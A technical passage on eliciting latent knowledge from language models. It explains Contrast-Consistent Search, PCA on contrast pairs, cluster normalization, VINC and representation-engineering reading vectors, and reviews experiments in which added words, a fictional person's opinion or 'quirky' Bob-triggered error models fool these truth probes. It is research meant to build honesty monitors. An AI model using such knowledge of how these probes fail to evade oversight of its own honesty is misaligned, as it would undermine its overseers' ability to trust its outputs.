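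*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes this problem and tests it by discarding some of the questions with one of the two answers. Performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80 on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, and 10/90 on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. Burns and colleagues trained without labels, but they had balanced all their datasets, which requires knowing the correct answers. For a question such as whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, almost all the correct answers would be No, and nobody could balance the dataset without first finding out which plans would be catastrophic.

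### The loss

CCS turns each normalized activation x̃ into a probability that the completion is true,

p(x) = σ(θ · x̃ + b)

where θ is the direction to be learned, b is a number called the bias, and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write x⁺ for the Yes completion and x⁻ for the No completion. The loss for a pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the average loss over all pairs. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The confidence term is small when at least one completion has a probability near zero.

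| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

A probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every completion a probability of 0.5 if there were no confidence term, or by classifying every completion as false if there were no consistency term. The top two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort the completions into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues score both labellings on the test set and report the better one. They also suggest a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the statement that both are true is also false. The group that this combined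 statement falls into is therefore the false one.

The consistency term also partly removes the effect of shared context, as subtraction does. Suppose truth adds 1 to θ · x̃ for the true completion and subtracts 1 for the false one, and b is zero. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the loss is 0.07. If the topic of the question adds 2 to both, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.73 and the loss rises to 1.00. Training therefore steers θ away from directions in which the topic shifts both completions together.

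Prediction cancels such shifts completely. CCS answers Yes if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). Since σ is an increasing function and both completions have the same b, this is the same as

θ · (x̃⁺ − x̃⁻) > 0

CCS projects the normalized difference vector onto θ, and the sign of the result determines the answer. The bias can influence which θ training finds, but it doesn't change the answer once θ is fixed.

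This helps explain an odd result in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), which reports follow-up experiments on two of the models that Burns and colleagues used. On test questions, the CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 every time. The probe often classified both completions as true or both as false. Accuracy was still high, because a pair with probabilities of 0.9 for Yes and 0.8 for No has a very high loss but still gives the right answer if Yes is correct. CCS probabilities are therefore a poor guide to whether a single statement is true, even when the comparison between two completions is reliable.

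### Accuracy and sensitivity to wording

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019 to 2021 on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of an article, choosing the ending of a story and answering questions about everyday physics. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. The datasets averaged about nine templates each. Unless they say otherwise, the activations come from the last token in the last layer.

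They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the model reads the question and its choice is the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer word whatever the question, so a calibrated version shifts the threshold until the predictions are split evenly between the two answers. Like CCS, this version benefits from the balanced data. They also trained a logistic regression probe on the same activations with the correct labels, to serve as a ceiling. The table gives the accuracy of each method in per cent, including the principal-component variant described below.

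| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 66.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 83.7 |

The averages exclude T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat calibrated prompting by 4 points on average, but by just under 2 points without T5. The probe trained with labels did 12.5 points better than CCS, so the activations contained much information about the correct answers that CCS did not recover.

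CCS was less sensitive to wording than either form of prompting. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting and 6.9 for ordinary prompting. The probe trained with labels had an even lower standard deviation, 2.4 points, so the stability may come more from normalizing each template separately and training on all of them than from the CCS loss.

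Burns and colleagues also put a list of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA was the only model whose prompted answers became much worse, with accuracy falling from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, when it used activations from the model's encoder, which processes the input. It fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the decoder, which produces the answer. A list of correct answers had a similar effect to the absurd list, so the unusual text may have disrupted the output. The results therefore don't establish that the model represented the correct answers while outputting wrong ones.

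A version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words provides better evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output. Burns and colleagues put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the text of an Amazon review, and read the activation at the end. CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the best answer they could extract from the model's output at that position.

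The direction also worked across tasks. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, about the same as probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This makes it unlikely that the probes had only learned which answer was more common in a particular dataset. However, Burns and colleagues normalized each test dataset separately, so classifying even one question still requires a collection of questions in the same format.

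*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate in GPT-J's last layer, though a probe trained with labels still did well. The added text hurt CCS less eight layers earlier. This may be because the last layer of a model like GPT-J mainly holds information about the next token, and after such a remark the next token depends less on whether the answer was right.

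### Taking the top principal component instead

After normalization, the difference vectors should lie near δ and −δ, so PCA should find the truth direction without any loss function. Burns and colleagues also tried this, taking the first principal component of the normalized differences and sorting the pairs by the sign of their projection onto it. They compare this to the gender PCA of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which started from labelled pairs.

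The top component averaged 69.2%, or 97% of the accuracy of CCS. This overstates how close the two methods are, because guessing would score about 50%. The top component achieved about 91% of CCS's improvement over guessing and half of its advantage over calibrated prompting. Another variant searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, by minimising the variance within the clusters divided by the total variance. Stretching a coordinate can change which direction PCA finds, but it doesn't change this ratio for a given split of the pairs. This variant averaged 69.8%.

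On these averages, the contrast pairs and the normalization account for most of the performance, and the consistency loss adds about 2 points. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* supports this with experiments on random probes. On some easy datasets, untrained directions chosen at random averaged 75% accuracy. Choosing the better of the two labellings keeps any probe from scoring below 50%, but that alone would not raise the average to 75%. If truth dominates the normalized differences, though, even a direction only weakly aligned with it will separate many of the pairs. In a reply to the post, Burns agreed that random probes are a useful baseline but doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. He added that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

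The exact form of the CCS loss matters little. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) replaced it with a loss based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its members. One setting of the new loss gave a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS, and another seemed to give slightly higher accuracy. Contrast pairs are also useful when labels are available. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, and logistic regression on contrast pairs performed best.

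The similar results of PCA and CCS are not a coincidence. For any direction u, the variance that PCA maximises splits into three terms:

Var(u · x̃⁺ − u · x̃⁻) = Var(u · x̃⁺) + Var(u · x̃⁻) − 2 Cov(u · x̃⁺, u · x̃⁻)

The two variances are large when the projections are far from zero, which the confidence term also rewards. The last term is large when the two completions move in opposite directions. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, interpret this term as encouraging consistency between a statement and its negation, and they built a later method on the same decomposition. PCA on paired differences therefore contains a version of both CCS terms.

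### When the consistency criterion matters

T0 is an exception to the pattern. Its top component was right only 58.9% of the time, against 77.6% for CCS, and the standard deviation across templates was 13 points. The average excludes T0, so it doesn't reflect this failure.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found similar failures in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They compared CCS and the top component on nine datasets, reading the activations at the answer token and at the full stop after it. At the answer token, the two methods were about equally accurate on most datasets. At the full stop, the top component was close to guessing on three datasets where CCS did well:

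| Dataset | CCS (median of 30 runs) | Top principal component | Best of the top five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

The difference vectors still contained information about truth, but something else varied more. The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose that along one direction, truth adds 1 to the true completion and subtracts 1 from the false one. The difference is then 2 or −2, with a variance of 4. Along another direction, each completion has independent noise with a variance of 3. The difference there has a variance of 6, so PCA ranks the noise direction first.

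Schouten and Bloem avoid this by subtracting both variances and maximising only what is left, −2 Cov(u · x̃⁺, u · x̃⁻). In the example, truth scores 2 and the noise scores zero. A topic that shifts both completions together gets a negative score. Their method finds the best direction by solving an eigenvalue problem, so unlike CCS it does not depend on a random starting point. At the full stop, it scored 93% on comparisons, 99% on cities and 93% on Amazon reviews.

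Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two CCS terms, on five datasets where CCS worked well. They used a symmetric version of the confidence term, which also rewards probabilities near 1. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only this term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. Burns and colleagues had introduced the confidence term to rule out the trivial answer of 0.5 for everything, but when Schouten and Bloem ruled out that answer in other ways, accuracy did not recover. They conclude that the term also pushes the probe towards directions with high variance. A direction in which the activations hardly vary is consistent only because both projections are close to zero. The truth direction is identifiable because the projections of the two completions each vary a lot along it but cancel each other.

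These results limit the claim that the contrast pairs, rather than the search method, are what make truth easy to find. The claim holds when truth is the largest remaining difference between the completions, because almost any method then finds it, including PCA. When other differences are larger, a criterion based on consistency can still find truth, but only if those differences do not also reverse between Yes and No. For example, on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the strongest direction that Schouten and Bloem found tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second strongest predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

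### A direction that separates and a direction that captures

CCS can find a direction that sorts statements well without finding δ. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports follow-up experiments that repeated CCS 20 times, with each new direction required to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly across the rounds. For UnifiedQA, removing the first CCS direction from the activations lowered a new probe's accuracy from 92% to 91%.

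The labelled average described earlier, which estimates δ, is the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. Removing this one direction reduced the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels to about 50%. It therefore captured essentially all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, while the CCS direction captured only part of it.

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose true statements have the activation (1, 1) and false ones (−1, −1). Either coordinate alone classifies every statement correctly. Removing the first coordinate leaves the second intact, so a new probe is just as accurate. Removing the direction (1, 1) moves every statement to (0, 0), so no probe can distinguish true from false. Training a probe for accuracy does not favor (1, 1) over either coordinate if the classes are already well separated.

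Burns argued in his reply that the 20 probes may not represent 20 different features. If they all sort the statements into the same two groups, they are equivalent for answering questions, and he thought the mean-difference result suggested that there is only one truth-like feature. He proposed using CCS's predictions as labels and computing the difference between the two group means. CCS would then supply the signs that plain averaging lacks.

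Schouten and Bloem similarly distinguish the direction that best separates two classes from the direction along which an activation must move to change class. The two are the same if truth is unrelated to other features, but can differ if it is correlated with them. Someone who only wants answers needs the separating direction, but steering the model or removing a concept requires the direction of movement, which averaged differences estimate when the signs are known.

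The property that the direction represents is also uncertain. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the output of a CCS probe as the model's internal estimate of truth. In his reply, Burns agreed that nobody yet knew whether the feature corresponds to a model's beliefs. The loss requires only that the probe give opposite answers for the two completions, and properties other than truth can satisfy that requirement.

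## Random words and stated opinions that survive the subtraction

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that every yes-or-no property of the questions, not just the correct answer, has a probe with the lowest possible CCS loss. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added an irrelevant word or a fictional person's opinion to the prompts, CCS often sorted the questions by that addition instead of by the correct answer. Part of the addition's effect cancelled because both completions of a question contained it, but the model's representation of how the addition combined with the answer remained.

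### A zero-loss probe for any property

Let h(q) be 1 if question q has some property and 0 if it does not. The property could be that the question contains the word "cat", or that a coin tossed for that question came up heads. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Its CCS loss on each pair is

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² + min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0 + 0

The consistency term is zero because p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) both equal h(q). The confidence term is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is zero. CCS answers each question using the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is also h(q), so the probe's answers match the chosen property exactly. A set of N questions has 2ᴺ such properties, all with zero loss, and the correct answers are one of them.

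Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe can be changed to give any chosen answers without affecting its loss. Wherever the original probe gives an unwanted answer, the changed probe replaces p with 1 − p for both completions. For example, probabilities of 0.9 for Yes and 0.2 for No become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from Yes to No. The consistency term is 0.01 before and after. The proof requires the symmetric confidence term, which is also 0.01 in both cases, because the original confidence term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01.

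These proofs show that the probes exist, but not that a linear probe can compute the same outputs from activations or that training will find them. A linear probe often can compute them on the training questions because, as Schouten and Bloem point out, probing datasets can easily contain fewer texts than the activations have dimensions. A linear probe can then fit almost any classification of those questions. The classification carries over to new questions only if the activations encode the property.

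### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues used IMDb film reviews to find out which property CCS picks in practice. The ordinary prompt gives a review and states that its sentiment is "positive" or "negative". In the modified version, they added "Banana" after the answer for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half, so both prompts in a pair end in the same word, as in "positive. Banana" and "negative. Banana".

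They ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and read the activations at the last token in layer 30 of 80. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points. For comparison, they used the top principal component of the difference vectors and k-means, an algorithm that here sorts vectors into two clusters.

All three methods classified sentiment well with the ordinary prompts. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated Banana from Shed with high accuracy. The CCS probes split into two groups, and many of them separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

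The effect depended on the dataset and the model. Results were similar on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word. PCA and k-means still found the correct choice, while CCS sometimes found the correct choice and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words, although some CCS probes still found them.

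### What remains after subtraction

A small example shows how a word can survive. Leave truth aside for now, and suppose that one number in the activation has these values:

| Added word | After "positive" | After "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Shed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The average is 5. The main effect of the answer adds 1 after "positive" and subtracts 1 after "negative", and the main effect of the word adds 2 for Banana and subtracts 2 for Shed. Together with the average, these effects give 8 and 6 for Banana and 4 and 2 for Shed. The actual values for Banana are 1 higher after "positive" and 1 lower after "negative", while those for Shed are 1 lower after "positive" and 1 higher after "negative". These differences are the interaction between the word and the answer.

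Subtracting within each pair cancels the word's main effect. Normalizing the two groups of completions separately then removes the average difference of 2, which comes from the answer. This leaves a difference of 2 in the Banana pairs and −2 in the Shed pairs, so the sign identifies the word.

Let b_n be 1 if question n has Banana and −1 if it has Shed, and let η be the interaction's contribution to the difference vector. As before, z_n is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, and δ is the difference due to truth. With balanced data, the normalized difference vector is

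d̃_n = z_n δ + b_n η

The two terms have the same form because truth is also an interaction. Whether a completion is true depends on the question and the answer together, so a method that removed every interaction with the answer would also remove truth. If η is longer than δ, the top principal component tracks the words rather than truth.

CCS has a stricter requirement. A probe that gave 1 to every text containing Banana and 0 to every other text would be inconsistent, because both completions in a pair would get the same probability. To reach a low loss, the probe has to give these outputs:

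| Added word | After "positive" | After "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR). It is 1 when either the word is Banana or the answer is "negative", but not both. A linear probe cannot produce the pattern from one number for the word and another for the answer, because no straight line separates the two 1s from the two 0s. The activations must also contain the combination of word and answer. In the first table, the combination shares its number with the word's main effect, so CCS would need another number that records the word alone to subtract that effect.

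If the correct answers are known, each difference can be multiplied by z_n, which gives δ + z_n b_n η. The words are random, so z_n b_n is 1 about as often as −1, and the unwanted term averages toward zero. Over 1,000 pairs, the expected squared length of its average is |η|²/1,000. The added word is therefore an ordinary interaction that averaging reduces. PCA and CCS are vulnerable to it because they have no labels and must look for variation instead of taking an average.

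### Why a model might represent the combination

It is unclear why a model would represent whether "positive" occurs with Banana. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, doubted that models did this and ran experiments on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country and their 1,500 negations. Marks put "Alice:" before half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" before the rest.

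Linear probes trained with labels could identify the name, the presence of "not", and the XOR of the two with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. A probe can get 75% on XOR even if the model doesn't represent the combination, because a straight line can classify three of the four cases correctly, but these probes did much better. Marks then centred the statements with and without "not" separately, as CCS does with Yes and No. After that, a linear probe could no longer identify the presence of "not", but it could still identify the XOR.

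A large network mixes its inputs in so many ways that some direction might carry the combination by chance. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still read the name and "not", but did no better than 75% on the XOR of the two. The shuffled model still had its nonlinear layers, so those alone do not seem to be enough to produce the combination.

Marks gave the most weight to the idea that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with the combination, and that a probe can add up these weak signals. A commenter on the post suggested interference instead. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, have a fixed amount of attention to distribute. If some heads help represent both features, the model will represent each one slightly differently when the other is present. Any such systematic difference is an interaction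 that a probe can read, even if the model doesn't use it.

The XOR of a and b might also be useful. If later layers can read it along with a and b, they can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b linearly. Computing many such combinations early would give later layers more features to use, even if most turned out not to matter.

Marks found that the combination was much less prominent than its parts. "Not" and the name appeared in the first and third principal components of the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth. This may explain why such combinations cause problems for contrast pairs in particular. Subtraction and normalization remove the larger main effects that would otherwise obscure the combination, leaving only truth and other interactions alongside it.

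The finding may not hold for every model. Another commenter tried to reproduce it in a different model, using a name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes classified each feature with over 90% accuracy but reached at most 75% on their XOR.

### Stated and implied opinions

Real datasets rarely contain random words, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried the more natural case of a stated opinion. They introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and stated after each review that she thinks it is positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. Each completion then ended with "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

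The interaction now indicates whether the answer agrees with Alice. In Chinchilla, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. Stating the opinion once was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5, but it took about five statements in T5-FLAN-XXL. The problem occurred at every Chinchilla layer tested.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than what Alice believes. A researcher could separate these explanations by expressing Alice's opinion in different words from the answer.

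In another experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and half of the texts were about companies. Each prompt began with worked examples in which Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company. She explains that she gives wrong answers in those cases because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, while doing fairly well on other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly chose the correct topic.

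*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) repeated these experiments on smaller models and found weaker effects. With Alice's stated opinion, CCS averaged only 56% accuracy on Mistral-7B, but few of the probes predicted the opinion. With the implied opinion, none of the probes predicted it, and the top principal component classified every text correctly.

Laurito and colleagues think the difference is due to size, since Mistral-7B has a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla. But when Alice avoided companies in the examples, Mistral-7B's own accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96% to 39%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97% to 17%. The smaller models therefore did respond to the information about Alice, but in Mistral-7B the correct choice was still the most prominent difference between the completions at the layer where Laurito and colleagues read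 the activations.

The experiments bear on a disagreement about how many truth-like features a model has. Burns expected few enough that researchers could inspect each one and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs would satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own.

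### Changes of template

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt, even without an added distraction. Farquhar and colleagues tested three templates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default template asks whether an answer is true or false. The literal template adds instructions to read the question literally and avoid common myths, and the professor template attributes the responses to a Professor Smith who received those instructions. For Chinchilla, the default template gave lower accuracy than the other two, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic for the two T5 models.

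Laurito and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements. The top component was 66% accurate with the default template and 79% accurate with both the literal and professor templates. CCS averaged 66% with the default template, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor one. A probe trained with labels reached 81% with all three. The activations therefore contained about as much linearly readable information about truth with each template, but that information was more prominent with some templates than with others.

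In the additive model, a single template gives the direction δ + α_t, whose length and angle can both change with the template. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the wording should not matter if the methods detect what a model knows. This is less clear for TruthfulQA, because instructions to avoid myths can change which answers count as true in the text. They also argue, more convincingly, that someone without labels has no principled way to choose a template, because they cannot tell which one gives the most accurate probe.

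### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed correcting for distractions with the part of the context that subtraction normally discards. They average the two activations in each pair, which keeps the main effect of the added word and largely cancels the contributions of the answer and of truth. In the first table, the average is 7 for Banana pairs and 3 for Shed pairs. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalize the positive and negative completions within each cluster instead of across the whole dataset.

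Let τ be the amount by which the effect of truth itself depends on the word, and w the difference due to the answer, as before. The original difference vector is

d_n = w + b_n η + z_n (δ + b_n τ)

Every pair in the Banana cluster has b_n = 1, so w + η is the same throughout the cluster and normalization removes it. If the correct answers are balanced, this leaves z_n(δ + τ) in the Banana cluster and z_n(δ − τ) in the Shed cluster. The method thus removes the interaction between the word and the answer, but not the interaction between the word and truth. If τ were larger than δ, the top component would follow τ, and the true completions after Banana would lie on the opposite side from those after Shed.

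The table shows accuracy in per cent for Mistral-7B, with CCS averaged over 50 probes.

| Addition to the prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | Top component | Top component with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy, except for the top component when the prompt stated an opinion. Results for five other models were broadly similar, although the gain was smaller with opinions than with random words, and clustering made the Phi-2 probes worse in the opinion experiment. When each of the three templates was used alone, clustering changed accuracy by no more than one point, as the formula predicts, because a single template has no groups of pairs to separate.

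The method assumes that a pair's average contains no information about the correct answer, which Laurito and colleagues describe as a potential limitation. With film reviews, for example, both completions share the review's sentiment, so their average contains it too. If the algorithm sorted the reviews into positive and negative clusters, every pair in a cluster would have the same correct answer, and normalization would remove truth completely. The problem is milder in small clusters, which the algorithm allowed to be as small as five pairs. In a cluster of five, chance imbalances remove on average a fifth of the variance due to truth.

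The distraction must also have a main effect large enough to form clusters. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked which was more correct. Each prompt also mentioned a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Mentioning the professor's answer reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points, and clustering did not appreciably help CCS or PCA. Alice's opinion took only two forms, but the professor's answer was a different number in almost every problem, so the pairs may not have formed two groups that the algorithm could find.

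Less prominent distractions affected accuracy less. When Canavan and colleagues changed the punctuation of one solution, the accuracy of most methods changed by at most 5 points, and when they changed the tense, it changed by at most 2. Features that were already in the data could interfere more. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched whether the statements were left-wing or right-wing more closely than whether they were correct. Only combinations of many principal components avoided this, and they did not do so reliably on other datasets.

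### Agreement across paraphrases

EleutherAI tried to identify truth by adding the condition that a truth direction should give similar results for all paraphrases of a statement, since rewording should not change whether the statement is true. Its method, VINC, combines variance, invariance to paraphrase and negative covariance.

For a direction u, let y⁺ and y⁻ be the projections of the Yes and No completions onto u. Each question appears in several wordings. Write ȳ⁺ and ȳ⁻ for a question's average projections across its wordings, and V⁺ and V⁻ for the variance across wordings, averaged over all questions. VINC finds the unit vector u that maximises

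k₁ [Var(ȳ⁺) + Var(ȳ⁻)] − k₂ [V⁺ + V⁻] − 2k₃ Cov(ȳ⁺, ȳ⁻)

The researcher chooses the non-negative weights k₁, k₂ and k₃. The k₁ term rewards directions along which questions differ, the k₂ term penalises disagreement between paraphrases, and the k₃ term rewards opposite movement of the two completions. As in Schouten and Bloem's method, the best direction solves an eigenvalue problem. With k₁ = k₃ and k₂ = 0, the method is the same as PCA on the difference vectors, averaged over wordings. A later version, VINC-S, adds a term that uses labels to reward distance between the means of true and false statements.

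The k₂ term targets interactions with the template, but whether it removes an added word depends on how the word is distributed among the paraphrases. Suppose truth gives projections of 0.5 for true completions and −0.5 for false ones along one direction, which then scores 0.5k₁ + 0.5k₃. Along another direction, the combination of word and answer gives projections of 1 and −1. If every wording of a question contains the same word, the projections are the same across paraphrases, and this direction scores 2k₁ + 2k₃, four times as much as truth. If half of the wordings of each question contain Banana and half contain Shed, the averages are zero and the direction scores −2k₂. Paraphrases therefore remove only what varies among the wordings of a question. Ordinary rewording would not change Alice's opinion, so to remove it a researcher would have to know about it and vary it deliberately.

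EleutherAI tested the method on the quirky models, which were fine-tuned to make errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice", which the models answer correctly, and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The method's best settings averaged 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for the labelled difference in means and 0.611 for the PCA version. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful and concluded that paraphrase invariance might be slightly useful.

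The best settings gave no weight to the k₃ term, and adding it lowered the average across layers. Schouten and Bloem got good results using only that term, but they tested their probes on the same kind of data they had trained them on, while EleutherAI's probes had to work in contexts where the model gives wrong answers. EleutherAI's contrast pairs also included the answer, whereas the fine-tuning had trained the models at the end of the question. The probes therefore used activations unlike those from fine-tuning, which may have limited every method in the comparison.

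## Honest and dishonest instructions before the same statement

Researchers who create the contrast know which member of each pair is which, so they do not need a method like CCS. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, told a chat model to pretend to be an honest person or a dishonest one, and followed both instructions with the same statement. Subtracting the activations cancels the statement's main effect, but the two instructions differ in more than honesty, and those other differences recur in every pair.

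### Two kinds of template

Zou and colleagues distinguish concepts, which a text contains to some degree, from functions, which are things a model does. For a concept, they use a template that prompts the model to assess its amount. For truthfulness, they instruct the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, give a question and an answer, and end with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". Only the question and answer change from text to text.

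Their template for a function changes the instruction and keeps the model's reply the same. For honesty, the user's message is "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "a dishonest" in place of "an honest". The researchers fill in the model's reply with a true statement from an existing dataset.

Subtraction does much less with the first kind of template, because Zou and colleagues by default pair the texts at random, so that the two members usually differ in topic. If a and a′ are the activations for two independently chosen texts, and C is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

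E[(a − a′)(a − a′)ᵀ] = 2C

Random pairing removes only the baseline and the effect of the template, so unless the differences are rescaled, PCA on random pairs finds the same first component as PCA on single activations. That component matches the concept only if the concept varies more than topic does, and asking about the concept seems to help. On a dataset of more and less pleasant scenarios, accuracy was much lower when Zou and colleagues left out the question about happiness.

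### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues call their procedure linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. For a concept, they usually record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to state how much of the concept is present, but they can also record it at the word for the concept itself. When they added a remark suggesting a random answer, accuracy on the scenarios in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the word "happiness".

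For a function, they cut the statement off after each token and read the last remaining token. A ten-token statement gives ten pairs, but all ten share a topic, so together they reduce the topic term of the error formula no more than one pair would.

The next steps turn the activations into a direction:

1. Subtract the activations within each pair and scale every difference to length one, so that no pair dominates because its difference is long.
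2. Reverse the sign of every second difference.
3. Apply PCA and take the first component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector.
4. Choose its sign. PCA cannot distinguish a vector from its negative, so they use labels to make honest examples score higher than dishonest ones.

Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. The score of a new text is the dot product of its activation with the reading vector. Zou and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised because nobody has to label the statements, but when the instructions are opposed, the instruction is itself a label.

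The second step is easy to overlook. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) does it explicitly by computing half of 4,000 differences from slow to fast reasoning and the rest from fast to slow. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions of PCA. One centres each pair on its own mean, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, which has the same effect as reversing signs. The other applies PCA to differences that all run the same way. If the PCA routine centres these differences, the concept is lost.

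### When PCA recovers the mean difference

Let each difference be δ + ε, where ε has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For now, δ includes any confound, since neither PCA nor the mean can separate the two. Multiply each difference by r, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the results average to zero. Since r² = 1, the matrix that PCA analyses is

E[r²(δ + ε)(δ + ε)ᵀ] = δδᵀ + E[δεᵀ] + E[εδᵀ] + E[εεᵀ] = δδᵀ + Σ

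The two middle terms vanish because ε averages to zero. Along a unit vector u, the variance is

(u · δ)² + uᵀΣu

If ε spreads equally in all directions, the second term is the same for every u and the first is largest when u points along δ, so PCA finds the same line as the mean. If ε spreads unequally, the first component lies exactly along δ only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that variation along δ is uncorrelated with variation perpendicular to it. The variance of ε along δ plus |δ|² must also exceed the variance in every perpendicular direction.

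For example, let δ be (2, 0), and suppose half the statements are about animals and half about cities. The table shows four ways the differences could depend on the topic, before any rescaling.

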